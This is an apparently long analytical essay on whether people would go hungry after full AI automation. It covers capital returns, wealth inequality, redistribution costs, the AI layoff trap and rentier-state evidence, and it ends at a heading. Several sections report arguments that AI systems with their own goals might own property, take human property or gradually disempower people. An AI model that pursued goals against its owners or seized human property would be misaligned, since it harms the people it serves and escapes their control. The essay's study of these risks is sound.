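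People who lose their savings now can usually go back to work and save again. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this makes people fairly relaxed about the economy, and that he finds it hard to see how anyone could recover from losing their capital once their work was worthless. Trammell says the same of people who spend too much, and adds that their heirs couldn't recover either. Some families already use trusts to stop descendants from spending the capital, but a trust can't protect someone who has to sell shares to buy food. They might also have to sell at a bad price, since share prices can fall when interest rates rise, even if dividends are growing.

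### Half the people, 1 percent of the shares

High returns don't help people who have nothing to invest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by one estimate, more than 0.9 for stocks. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth is now, or even more unequal if profits went mainly to shareholders.

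If 100 people owned 100 shares of stock in the same proportions as American households in 2023, the richest person would have 54 shares and the next nine people would have 39. The next 40 would have six, and the poorest 50 would have one among them.

Even that one share might be enough if the economy grew. The United States produces roughly $90,000 per person a year, so these 100 people produce $9 million. If all of it went to shareholders, the poorest 50 would get $90,000, or $1,800 each. In an economy six times as large, they would get $10,800 each. Reaching that size would take about seven years at 30 percent annual growth, or about 60 years at 3 percent. This result is more favorable to the optimists than the Gini coefficients suggest. But it is an average over 50 people, most of whom own no shares, and it assumes that nobody sells their shares in the meantime and that necessities don't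 get more expensive.

The poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of all wealth, by estimates from the early 2020s, or roughly $4,000 each after adjusting for local prices. At a 50 percent annual return, that would bring in $2,000 a year, enough to keep a person alive in many countries at today's prices. But the $4,000 is also an average that includes people with nothing.

### Which assets would earn the high returns?

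Many people with modest wealth hold much of it in an ordinary house, which Trammell expects to earn little in an automated economy. As the table shows, owning a house could still save someone's life because she wouldn't have to pay rent. But she would still need money for food, and if machines made most houses worth less, she couldn't borrow much against hers.

Companies that build their business around AI from the start would probably grow fastest, and small investors often can't buy into them. Duvenaud pointed out in August 2025 that Anthropic and xAI were still private, so ordinary people had no direct way to invest in either, even if they were sure AI would be the next big thing. He didn't think anyone had planned this. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. One explanation is that more of a modern firm's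 value lies in its technology. Outsiders find technology hard to value, and publishing the details would help competitors, so firms prefer a few large investors who can study the details privately.

Large investors have other advantages. Between 1980 and 2010, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which the economist Thomas Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. This weakens the argument that everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. AI could narrow the gap between large and small investors by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Small investors also already own small stakes in some private firms through public companies that have invested in them.

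The gap in returns greatly affects who ends up owning the economy, but it matters less for hunger. If the rich earned returns of 50 percent and everyone else earned 20, the rich would soon own nearly everything, but a renter with $54,000 could still pay for her necessities as long as their prices didn't rise.

### Albrecht's objection

A household needs all this capital only if it can't earn a living wage. Trammell and Patel predict that labor's share of income will go to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) argues that this would happen only under very specific conditions. He accepts that capital's share could rise, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent, but he sees only two ways for it to reach 100 percent.

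One way labor could lose its value is for machines to become perfect substitutes for people in every task. Even then, if a robot costs $700 a month, an employer will still pay $700 to a person who can do exactly the same work. Her share of total income goes to zero only if robots keep multiplying. Albrecht therefore goes too far in saying that labor would be worthless however many machines there were.

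The other way is for capital to grow without limit even though people remain somewhat useful. For this, the next machine must always earn more than it costs to own:

MPK > δ + ρ

MPK, the marginal product of capital, is what one more machine adds to output in a year as a fraction of its price. The symbol δ is the fraction of its value that a machine loses each year, and ρ is the return that savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent. He thinks that cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because next year's model is better. A $100,000 machine would then have to bring in at least $33,000 a year, whether it was the first machine or the trillionth. If returns drop below that level, people stop adding machines and workers keep some share of income. Rapid progress therefore makes machines better substitutes for people but also makes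 them go out of date sooner.

This is a persuasive argument that labor's share of income won't fall to zero, but a less persuasive one that workers won't go hungry. Albrecht says that workers don't starve in his model, but the model treats all workers as the same. If workers got 20 percent of income and a few people with rare skills took most of that, the warehouse worker could still earn less than $900. Trammell and Patel don't predict that wages must be low. They and Albrecht mainly disagree about inequality and whether taxing capital would reduce it or just lower wages.

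In his model, people also couldn't live on small savings for long. Savers keep adding machines until the return, after depreciation, falls to the 3 to 5 percent they want. Returns of 50 percent would therefore be temporary, and a renter without a wage would eventually need between $216,000 and $360,000 in savings. Most people would still earn wages, but those whose work was worth little and who had missed the years of high returns would be in trouble.

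### What happened to the aristocracy

So far, the worker's shares have kept paying dividends even though she contributes nothing to the companies. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi criticizes Trammell and Patel for assuming this would continue. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

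Beren argues that owners can lose out even if nobody breaks the law. He starts with Europe's landowning aristocrats, who had most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Factories, railways and canals required big investments, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to own the new economy too. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or irrelevant, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

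He thinks they failed partly because capital changed its form. Factories and mines became better investments than farms, and most of the growth went to new firms that an established landowner didn't own. Buying a bit of everything wouldn't have solved this, just as an index fund today misses most startups. Industrialists could also keep profits that a landlord might have hoped to collect as rent, because only they knew what a factory could earn. With a farm, the landlord knew what the field would yield and could set the rent accordingly. Similarly, AI systems that ran companies might know far more about them than their human shareholders did. If those systems could own property, they would keep some of the profit and could invest it.

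The original owners' share of the economy can shrink a lot over time even if they lose only a little of it in each round of growth. If they keep 99 percent of their share each time, they own half of the economy after 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents probably capture less than 50 percent of new value in practice. If their share halves each time, they own less than 1 percent after seven rounds.

But people can get richer while their share shrinks. If the economy doubles in each round, owners whose share halves each time stay exactly as wealthy, and owners who keep 99 percent of their share nearly double their wealth. Beren thinks people would probably live much better during this period, and notes that a minor rich family with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago. The aristocracy is a good precedent for the loss of human power, which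 is Beren's subject, but a weak one for starvation.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued about how well the nobles had done. One said that their heirs are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, since 18th-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles and very few of their descendants live off land now. Nobody had figures for what happened to the rest. A third reader's objection to the comparison seems stronger. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, the owners would be like aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with their own loyal industrialists, and they would lose much less of their wealth. Beren's argument therefore depends heavily on AI systems that own things and pursue their own goals. He sees little economic reason to build such systems, though he expects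 somebody eventually will.

Duvenaud uses the same example in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The English aristocrats had land and political connections, and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they gained little of the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer. The monarchy lost more, as a king who had owned everything and held absolute power became a figurehead with a small income. Duvenaud fears that people would end up like that king, nominally in charge of a machine economy that they neither run nor understand and that is hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's.

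He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever. This matters a great deal for the question of hunger, because a small rent might be enough to keep people fed.

### Would machines respect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that machines would have reason to leave human property alone if they relied on the same laws and markets as people. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues for a similar conclusion in AXRP's episode *48* (2026). He proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own property. They would then have savings to lose if property became insecure, even if they had no use for people.

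His example is Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they don't because everyone else would worry that their own property could be taken next, and people who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work or invest. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause of the fall.

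Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that Alaskans do useful work, while people in this scenario don't. He says machines could take property from everyone who produces nothing, and productive machines would have no reason to fear the same treatment. Assadi answers that productive machines will eventually become obsolete too. A machine that has savings and expects newer models to replace it would not want a rule that the useless lose everything. Filan thinks engineers might keep upgrading a machine in ways that wouldn't work on a person. If so, machines might never expect to become useless, and Assadi's argument would be much weaker. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too.

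Filan has some historical support. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords give up most of their rented farmland for much less than it was worth. All three economies then grew very fast, and other owners kept investing. A state can evidently take property from one group of rentiers without frightening other owners, if those owners can see how they differ from that group. A rule that took property only from humans would be at least as easy to understand.

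The best evidence that people could live on what they own comes from retirees and heirs. Millions of them live on assets without working, and younger, stronger people rarely propose to rob them. But retirees vote, most of them worked for decades, and nearly every worker has parents and hopes to retire. Assadi himself puts little weight on the comparison with retirees, because people have special norms about the old. Heirs may be a closer match to economically unnecessary people, since many have never contributed anything. But their property still depends on courts and police staffed by people, most of whom own something or hope to.

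Someone would also have to stop the machines from taking people's property. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that valued the monkeys could protect the forest, but without one, whoever lives next to the trees has a reason to clear a few more. Alaska has such a government above it, but machines belonging to rival companies or countries might not. Each could then gain by taking a little, as long as the others kept the property system intact.

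Secure property rights would not help people who own nothing. Zvi says that if labor lost its value, these people would survive only through charity, from private donors or from a government they no longer had any power over. He also thinks the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could support them all.

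## Would growth keep everyone well off and make governance less important?

Zvi expects a fully automated economy to be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone who owns nothing. Others go further and expect most people to live far better than they do now, even if wages fall to almost nothing. Their main argument is that people don't need more food when the economy grows, so the share of output needed to keep everyone alive should shrink.

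### The cost of keeping everyone alive

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, at 2021 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. Its *Poverty* overview puts their number at 811 million in 2026. In the same dollars, the world produces roughly $180 trillion a year.

Full automation could leave many more people without an income, so the table also shows the cost of supporting all 8.3 billion people alive if none of them earned anything. The cost of exact top-ups is based on an average shortfall of $1 a day per extremely poor person.

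| Payment | Share of today's output | After tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact top-ups to $3 a day for 811 million people | 0.16% | 0.016% | 0.0016% |
| $3 a day for each of the 811 million | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| $3 a day for everyone | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $900 a month for everyone | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

Giving everyone the $900 a month that the warehouse worker needs would take half of what the world now produces. If production grew a hundredfold, it would take only half a percent.

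Governments can't make exact top-ups, because they don't know that one family is $1 short and its neighbor 10 cents. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of programs that rely on realistic information, using household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year, 5.5 times the shortfall it would remove. Worldwide, the cost would be about 0.3 percent of output, or $318 billion a year according to Stanford's business school.

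That estimate seems to use an older poverty line of $2.15 a day. The World Bank raised the line to $3 in 2025, as Kraus recounts in *Poverty's meteoric rise*, so the cost today is probably higher. *New estimates of the cost of ending poverty and its global distribution* (2024), which also predates the change, puts the cost at only $67 billion a year. The two estimates differ almost fivefold, but even the higher one is a small fraction of world output.

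Growth could also make up for poor information. After tenfold growth, paying everyone $3 a day would cost 0.5 percent of output, not much more than the targeted program would cost now. A government that rich could pay everybody instead of trying to work out who is poor.

These shares shrink only if necessities don't get more expensive as the economy grows, and scarce land could raise food prices sharply. Even then, the argument partly holds. Suppose land became so scarce that its owners received all of the world's income, and that every hectare earned the same. At ten people per hectare of grain, feeding everyone would take about 0.8 billion of the 13 billion ice-free hectares. Using that land for grain instead of computers would cost about 6 percent of world income. That covers only a basic diet, without housing or heat. An enormous economy could afford it, but Duvenaud fears that whoever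 was in charge might come to see it as a waste of land.

### Would the rich share, or take more?

As people grow richer, supporting someone else takes a smaller share of their income. The warehouse worker's necessities cost $10,800 a year, which is about 11% of a $100,000 income but only about 1% of a $1 million income. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, could let even the poor live like kings. It also suggests that voters who oppose wealth taxes now, while growth still depends on capitalism, might feel differently about taxing immortal plutocrats who do no work.

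Rich people would also have less to gain from taking what the poor have. Suppose everyone gets $900 a month to live on and owners receive the rest of the world's income. At today's output, owners could double their income by seizing those payments. In an economy 100 times as large, seizing them would raise owners' income by only half a percent, which would not be worth even a 1 percent risk of a revolution in which they lost everything they owned.

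This is a good argument against deliberate theft by people who already have plenty. It is less convincing if those people want to be richer or more powerful than a rival, because they may then never feel they have enough. Even so, supporting the poor would not put them far behind that rival. Suppose two companies each earn a 30 percent annual return. If one reinvests all its income and the other gives away half a percent of its income each year and reinvests the rest, the second would be about 3 percent smaller after 30 years.

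Neglect is a bigger problem, because people can starve even if no one gains from it. An owner who would never take food from the poor might still not pay to feed them. More than 100 people are already so rich that the earnings on their assets could end poverty in an entire country, according to a Berkeley research center quoted by Christian Daily, but the low cost of helping has not been enough to make them do it.

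People might not need help for long, though. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which investments return 1,000 times their value a year just after AI takes over all work, and the government pays everyone $50,000. A person who invested half of that would have $25 million a year later. Lower returns could also make people self-supporting, but more slowly. If the warehouse worker received $15,800 a year, spent $10,800 and invested $5,000 at 50 percent, she would have $23,750 after three years. She would need only $21,600 to live on her returns, provided that returns stayed that high and prices didn't rise.

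### "Life after work"

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the clearest statement of the optimistic view. Barnett thinks wages will probably crash below subsistence within a century, but he and his co-authors think living standards can rise even as wages collapse, because people can also live on investments, rent and government payments.

They expect automation to free adults from work as earlier machines freed children. Farm families once needed their children to work, sometimes from the age of five. Machines then made adults productive enough to support the whole family, and countries built schools and banned most child labor. This history shows that a society can decide to support people who produce nothing once it can afford to. But working children had parents who earned money and wanted to feed them, while under full automation the parents would be out of work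 too.

The authors also compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. The minimum pension for citizens is over $5,700 a month, and they can retire as early as 50. After full automation, trillions of digital workers and robots would take the migrants' place, and everyone would live like a Qatari citizen.

They call a tenfold increase in output "very conservative". They write that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the country could fix Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult an average of more than $150,000 a year.

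If the United States economy grew tenfold, the federal government could keep spending what it spends now and have about $159,000 a year left for each adult. It now collects about $5 trillion a year and spends about $7 trillion. Tenfold growth would raise its revenue to $50 trillion, which would leave $43 trillion for about 270 million adults.

The federal budget could therefore cover the payments, but only if other spending stayed the same size while the economy grew tenfold. If the military, health care and everything else also grew tenfold, the money would have to come from Social Security's own budget. That budget would grow from about $1.6 trillion to $16 trillion, or $59,000 per adult.

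Tax revenue also wouldn't automatically rise in proportion to output. About a third of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes, and much of the income tax falls on wages too. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to tax capital much more heavily to collect the same share of output. If it collected only half that share, it would have $25 trillion, leaving $67,000 per adult after paying for today's spending.

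But preventing starvation would cost far less than any of these sums. Paying every adult $10,800 would cost about $2.9 trillion, which is 1 percent of the larger economy's output and just under 10 percent of today's. The United States could therefore keep its adults alive without any growth if it were willing to raise taxes.

The authors run Mechanize, a company that works on automation, so they have a stake in the matter. They write that they want to bring this future about as soon as possible, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They still concede that people who have nothing but their wages might lead dreary lives and "perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has grown as incomes have risen, but they say much less about everyone else.

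### Less governance, or none?

These figures suggest that governments would need to make less effort to feed everyone, but not that it would no longer matter how people were governed. If a 1 percent tax were enough to feed everyone, a government that lost half the money along the way could still do it with a 2 percent tax.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. Someone would still have to collect the 1 percent, and that could be hard even though the share is small. Most of the income might go to a few companies that could easily hide it or move it to a country that doesn't tax them. A government that relied on those companies' machines to run its tax office, police and army might not be able to make them pay even a very low tax.

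The money also has to reach people. Administrators need to know who is alive, stop people from collecting payments meant for others, and get money or food to places without banks or safe roads. Even the program that Sahoo and colleagues describe would leave 1 percent of people below the poverty line. Paying everyone would avoid the mistakes governments make in judging who is poor, but it wouldn't help someone who is missing from government records or whose village is under siege.

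A payment that is small relative to the economy can also be a person's entire income. Today, if the American government stopped sending benefits for three months, most working-age adults could still buy food with their wages. If 270 million adults lived on payments totaling 1 percent of output, a three-month delay would leave most of them with nothing to spend. The delay would barely change the government's accounts, but the government's decisions would matter far more to citizens than they do now.

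In Qatar, migrants do most of the work, but most welfare benefits are only for citizens. A country's total output is therefore a poor guide to who can claim a share of it. Everyone would benefit from a fully automated economy only if everyone had a legal claim on its output similar to the one Qatari citizens have, and governments would have to create and enforce that claim.

People who became self-supporting after three years of payments would also depend on government, because they would need courts and police to protect their shares.

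Growth by itself has been slow to reach the poorest. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) reports a calculation by the economist David Woodward that assumed each country would keep growing at its existing rate. He found that growth alone would take more than a century to end extreme poverty, and that average world output would by then exceed $100,000 per person. The World Bank also calls growth necessary but "not enough". An automated economy could grow much faster than Woodward assumed, but his result shows that the world can become very rich on average while some people still live on a dollar or two a day.

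### Could automation shrink the economy?

*Life after work* says machines could not take most people's jobs without enormous gains in output. Many economic models give the same result. In one that the IMF (2016) published, robots are almost perfect substitutes for workers, and output per person rises while wages fall and inequality gets worse.

Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and colleagues (2015) describe an exception in *Robots Are Us*. Their model has two kinds of workers, those who write software and those who provide services. People work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. At some point, software starts to last longer before it needs replacing.

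When software becomes more durable, it is worth more, so at first firms pay more for it. But old software accumulates and competes with new software, which lowers the pay of the people who write it. Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with. Later generations can end up worse off than if the software had never improved.

The result shows that better technology can leave a country poorer, but it is far from a forecast of famine. The warehouse worker's pay would have to fall by more than 70 percent before it failed to cover her $900 a month. The model also doesn't describe full automation, since people still work in it.

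In *Robots*, three of the same economists (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) studied machines that can produce goods without any workers. In some versions of their model, small improvements in the machines made people poorer, while large ones made them better off in the long run. Harm was more likely when people saved little. Transfers between generations could ensure that everyone gained, but a government would have to arrange them.

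### The layoff trap

Firms might also threaten growth by laying off the workers whose spending they depend on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could happen even if every firm saw it coming. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales, because most of the loss falls on its competitors.

Suppose ten identical firms employ people like the warehouse worker at $3,000 a month, and AI can do each job for $900. Workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell, and those who are laid off recover 30 percent of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits. The paper uses the same proportions to illustrate its model. Each layoff then reduces the ten firms' combined sales by

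ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $3,000 = $1,050

where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, η is the share of lost wages that they recover, and w is the wage.

| Monthly effect of replacing one worker | On the firm that does it | On all ten firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Lost sales | $105 | $1,050 |
| Gain before the cost of fitting AI into the business | $1,995 | $1,050 |

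Suppose the extra monthly cost of fitting AI into the business is spread evenly across jobs, from almost nothing for the easiest to automate to $3,000 for the hardest. Each firm replaces workers until this cost reaches $1,995, when 66.5 percent of jobs have been automated. If the firms could act together, they would stop at $1,050, or 35 percent. Acting separately, they raise their profits by an average of only $35 a month per original job, compared with $184 if they acted together.

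The trap is worse when AI is more expensive. If AI cost $2,500 a month instead of $900 and were equally easy to use for every job, each firm would still gain $395 by replacing a worker, whatever the others did. The firms would therefore replace all their workers and together lose $550 per job. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would profit by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can fully remove this incentive, by charging each firm for the sales its competitors lose because of its layoffs.

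This could plausibly lead firms to automate too fast, but it gives little reason to expect a shortage of goods. In the basic model, firms produce exactly as much after the layoffs as before. Customers have less to spend, so prices fall and profits fall with them. If the firms sold food, there would be just as much of it, and anyone who still had an income could buy more. The laid-off workers would be in trouble even though food was cheaper, because they would have little money.

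The trap also matters less to owners as full automation approaches. If AI cost nothing, replacing a worker would save $3,000 and cost the firms $1,050 in sales, a joint gain of $1,950. If AI were also easy to use for every job, the ten firms would choose to replace everyone even if they could coordinate, so competition would no longer push them to automate more than they wanted. Their workers would still lose their wages.

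Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that a crisis is already under way. The clearest sign of a crisis would be profits falling during mass layoffs, which they say would take much larger and faster layoffs than any so far.

### What owners do with their profits

Whether lost wages would drag down the whole economy depends on what happens to the money firms save. In the basic model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, but in another version they spend some. If the owners of the ten firms spent half their profits this way, the firms would replace 63.6 percent of workers instead of 66.5 percent, still far above 35 percent.

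But owners can also spend their money on robots, chips and power plants, and the firms that make these things need supplies of their own. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, says AI may already be supporting the American economy, because firms are spending heavily on data centers and equipment and people whose shares have risen in value are buying more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries to their model would make the problem worse, since a laid-off worker cuts back on everything. That would be true if owners left their profits unspent, but if they invested them, spending would move from one industry to another and the total might not fall.

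The two pessimistic papers make opposite assumptions about owners. *Robots Are Us* assumes that owners are old people who spend all they have before they die, which leaves the country short of capital, whereas *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that owners spend too little, which leaves firms short of customers. Owners who invested most of their profits would avoid both problems, because they would build up capital and create demand for machines. The high returns that Trammell expects after full automation would give them good reason to invest. Sachs et al. note that robots would be unlikely to have such large effects in a model with a single, infinitely lived consumer, who would receive both the wages and the profits.

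Lasting decline is unlikely as long as owners can find profitable things to build, but a temporary slump is easier to imagine. If mass layoffs frightened investors into holding cash, spending could fall for a year or two, and a family without savings could go hungry while factories stood idle. Governments and central banks have experience with slumps like this, and could cut interest rates or send people money.

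Investment would keep output growing, but it wouldn't help people who had lost their wages buy food. Suppose laid-off workers spend $100 billion less on groceries and owners spend $100 billion more on data centers. Total spending is the same, but grocers sell less food and will order less. The more easily owners' spending can replace workers' spending, the less firms as a whole lose when workers can no longer afford to shop.

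## Would governments provide for people whose work they do not need?

If firms no longer need the warehouse worker's labor or her spending, she will need a government to send her the missing $160. A rich government could easily afford it, but might not pay if governments have looked after their citizens mainly because they needed something from them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labor would weaken society's incentive to care about people.

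### What citizens have had to offer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud, give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States depend on their citizens to run the economy and government offices, pay taxes and fight wars. A government that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his secret police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

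AI could end governments' dependence on ordinary taxpayers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5 percent in the United States. Most of the rest came from taxes on people's wages and purchases. If machines produced nearly everything, governments would have to collect most of their money from the machines' owners, and could let schools and clinics decay without losing revenue. Robots could also replace soldiers, and software could replace the officials and judges who can now delay or refuse to carry out orders.

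Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors, including companies, would stop investing in people who no longer earned them money. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with a lot of oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. Neither argument requires AI systems to disobey their owners, or anyone to wish the public harm. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't feed themselves.

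Being needed mostly helps people who are free to withhold what others need. A worker who can strike has some power over her employer, but only if the strike costs the employer money. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," but history suggests that it can get very bad. Sugar planters in the Caribbean needed their slaves and still worked many of them to death, and eastern European landlords who were short of labor bound peasants to the land.

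### Competition between countries

A government that wanted to be generous might fear falling behind other countries. Duvenaud expects competition to force whichever party wins to take power away from its own people. He predicts that candidates would promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, but would disappoint their voters every time because they had no workable way to slow automation.

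Capital could also move abroad to avoid taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she puts all her new investment into the other country, it takes her around a decade to have twice as much there at returns of 5 percent a year, but only a year at returns of 100 percent.

The penalty for generosity depends on how much a country gives away. The table extends the earlier comparison of two companies, each earning 30 percent a year, to two rival countries. One country gives away a larger share of its output than the other.

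| Share of output given away each year | Size compared with the rival after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 percent smaller |
| 5 percent | 29 percent smaller |
| 20 percent | 76 percent smaller |

Rich countries now spend around a fifth of output on social programs, so a government that kept doing this could end up much weaker than a rival that didn't. But if the American economy grew tenfold, keeping every adult alive would take only about 1 percent of output, too little to make much difference to the competition. Competition therefore gives a government a good reason to cut spending on social programs, but only a weak reason to let people starve. During a war, though, rulers may be unwilling to spare even a small share, as Britain's war cabinet was when Bengal needed grain.

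### Recipients against one another

Duvenaud also worries about how living on transfers would affect politics. Today, one person can get richer without making her neighbor poorer. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, he says, people would be like baby birds cheeping for food, and whatever one got would leave less for the others.

Suppose a government has $900,000 a month for 1,000 people who each need $900 to live. If 200 of them convince the government that they deserve $1,200 each, the other 800 get only $825 each. Every group then has a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserves less support, and the government has to decide who is right. People might even stop wanting their neighbors to have free speech or a good education, since both would make the neighbors better at asking for money.

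Kuwait may be an example of a government reducing the number of people it provides for. Its citizens get generous benefits from oil revenue, and since 2024 the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. Officials gave fraud and dual nationality as reasons, so it isn't clear how much the cost of benefits influenced the decision.

Duvenaud concedes that recipients could also campaign together for a bigger budget, which would help all of them. A bigger budget would make their quarrels less dangerous too. If the government had $1.8 million for the same 1,000 people, the favored 200 could take $3,000 each and still leave $1,500 for each of the other 800.

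### A century of social spending

Governments have spent a century supporting more and more people who don't work. Barnett and colleagues report that public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of output in the early 1900s to between 15 and 35 percent now. They argue that if the rich controlled politics, most of this spending would have been cut long ago, and that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote.

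Most of this money goes to people whom taxpayers have personal reasons to support. Public pensions take roughly 8 percent of output in the average OECD country and health care roughly 6 percent, while unemployment benefits take less than 1 percent in an ordinary year. Pensioners vote, taxpayers expect to become pensioners themselves, and many taxpayers have a disabled relative.

Full automation would weaken the personal reasons for supporting transfers. Someone who owns robot factories doesn't expect to need them, and may not be related to anyone who does. But people who depend on transfers would have far more votes, because they would be most of the population. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to limit taxes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than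 wages.

The warehouse worker is more like a healthy unemployed adult than a retiree, and voters have been much less generous to that group than to retirees. In the United States, healthy adults without children can generally get food stamps for only three months in any three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. States can get exemptions for places with very high unemployment, so the limit might not apply in a crisis. But the rule is based on the assumption that people who want a job can usually find one, which would be false under full automation.

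The American government's response to the pandemic is more encouraging. In 2020 and 2021, it sent money to most households and raised unemployment benefits while much of the economy was shut. By the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits, poverty fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2021. It rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, after most of the aid had ended. A government can quickly support millions of people whose work it temporarily doesn't need. But voters expected these people to go back to work, and might feel differently about supporting them permanently.

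Pessimists have a harder time explaining why rich countries feed their prisoners. Prisoners produce little, taxpayers rarely identify with them, and in many places they can't vote. Law and ordinary decency seem to be enough to keep them fed, although they get little beyond survival.

### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Rentier states are the closest existing examples of states that don't need their people's work, since they get most of their revenue from a resource and little from taxing citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to support their argument, and so does *The Intelligence Curse*.

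An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center defines a rent as income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the government. Oil money fits this definition well. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls oil the easiest industry to tax and says it needs so much upfront investment that governments often end up owning it.

AI profits fit the idea of rent less well than oil revenue does. Many of the customers would be domestic, and the money would go first to private companies, which could move much of it abroad. The companies would also have to keep improving their systems to stay ahead of rivals, whereas oil stays in the ground until its owner wants to sell it. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik, 2017) favors a broader idea of rents that includes foreign aid, remittances and income from government manipulation of the economy. A state that lived on fees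 from a few licensed AI companies would probably count. But if the companies kept most of the money, people might go without help because their government was too poor to provide it, rather than because wealth had made it indifferent to them.

### What studies of oil and democracy found

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he accounted for differences in income. He found some evidence that governments with oil revenue use low taxes and generous spending to avoid demands for accountability, and some evidence that they spend more on repression.

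Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed the same countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that a country did not become less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, and in many versions of their test it became more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed these data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accepted that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 it has made dictatorships much less likely to become democratic. Foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. This fits the pessimists' argument, since oil seems to have hurt democracy only once governments got the money.

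Two other studies reached opposite conclusions. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck. He estimated that a country that discovers 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, is almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy three decades later. Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2012), in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, found that oil exporters became slightly more democratic after world oil prices rose between 1960 and 2007. Both could be right, because a few years of high prices may affect politics differently from decades of oil income.

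The evidence suggests that oil revenue has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, though researchers still disagree about how much. There is less evidence about whether oil destroys established democracies. None of these studies measured whether people had enough to eat, and some dictators feed their people well.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

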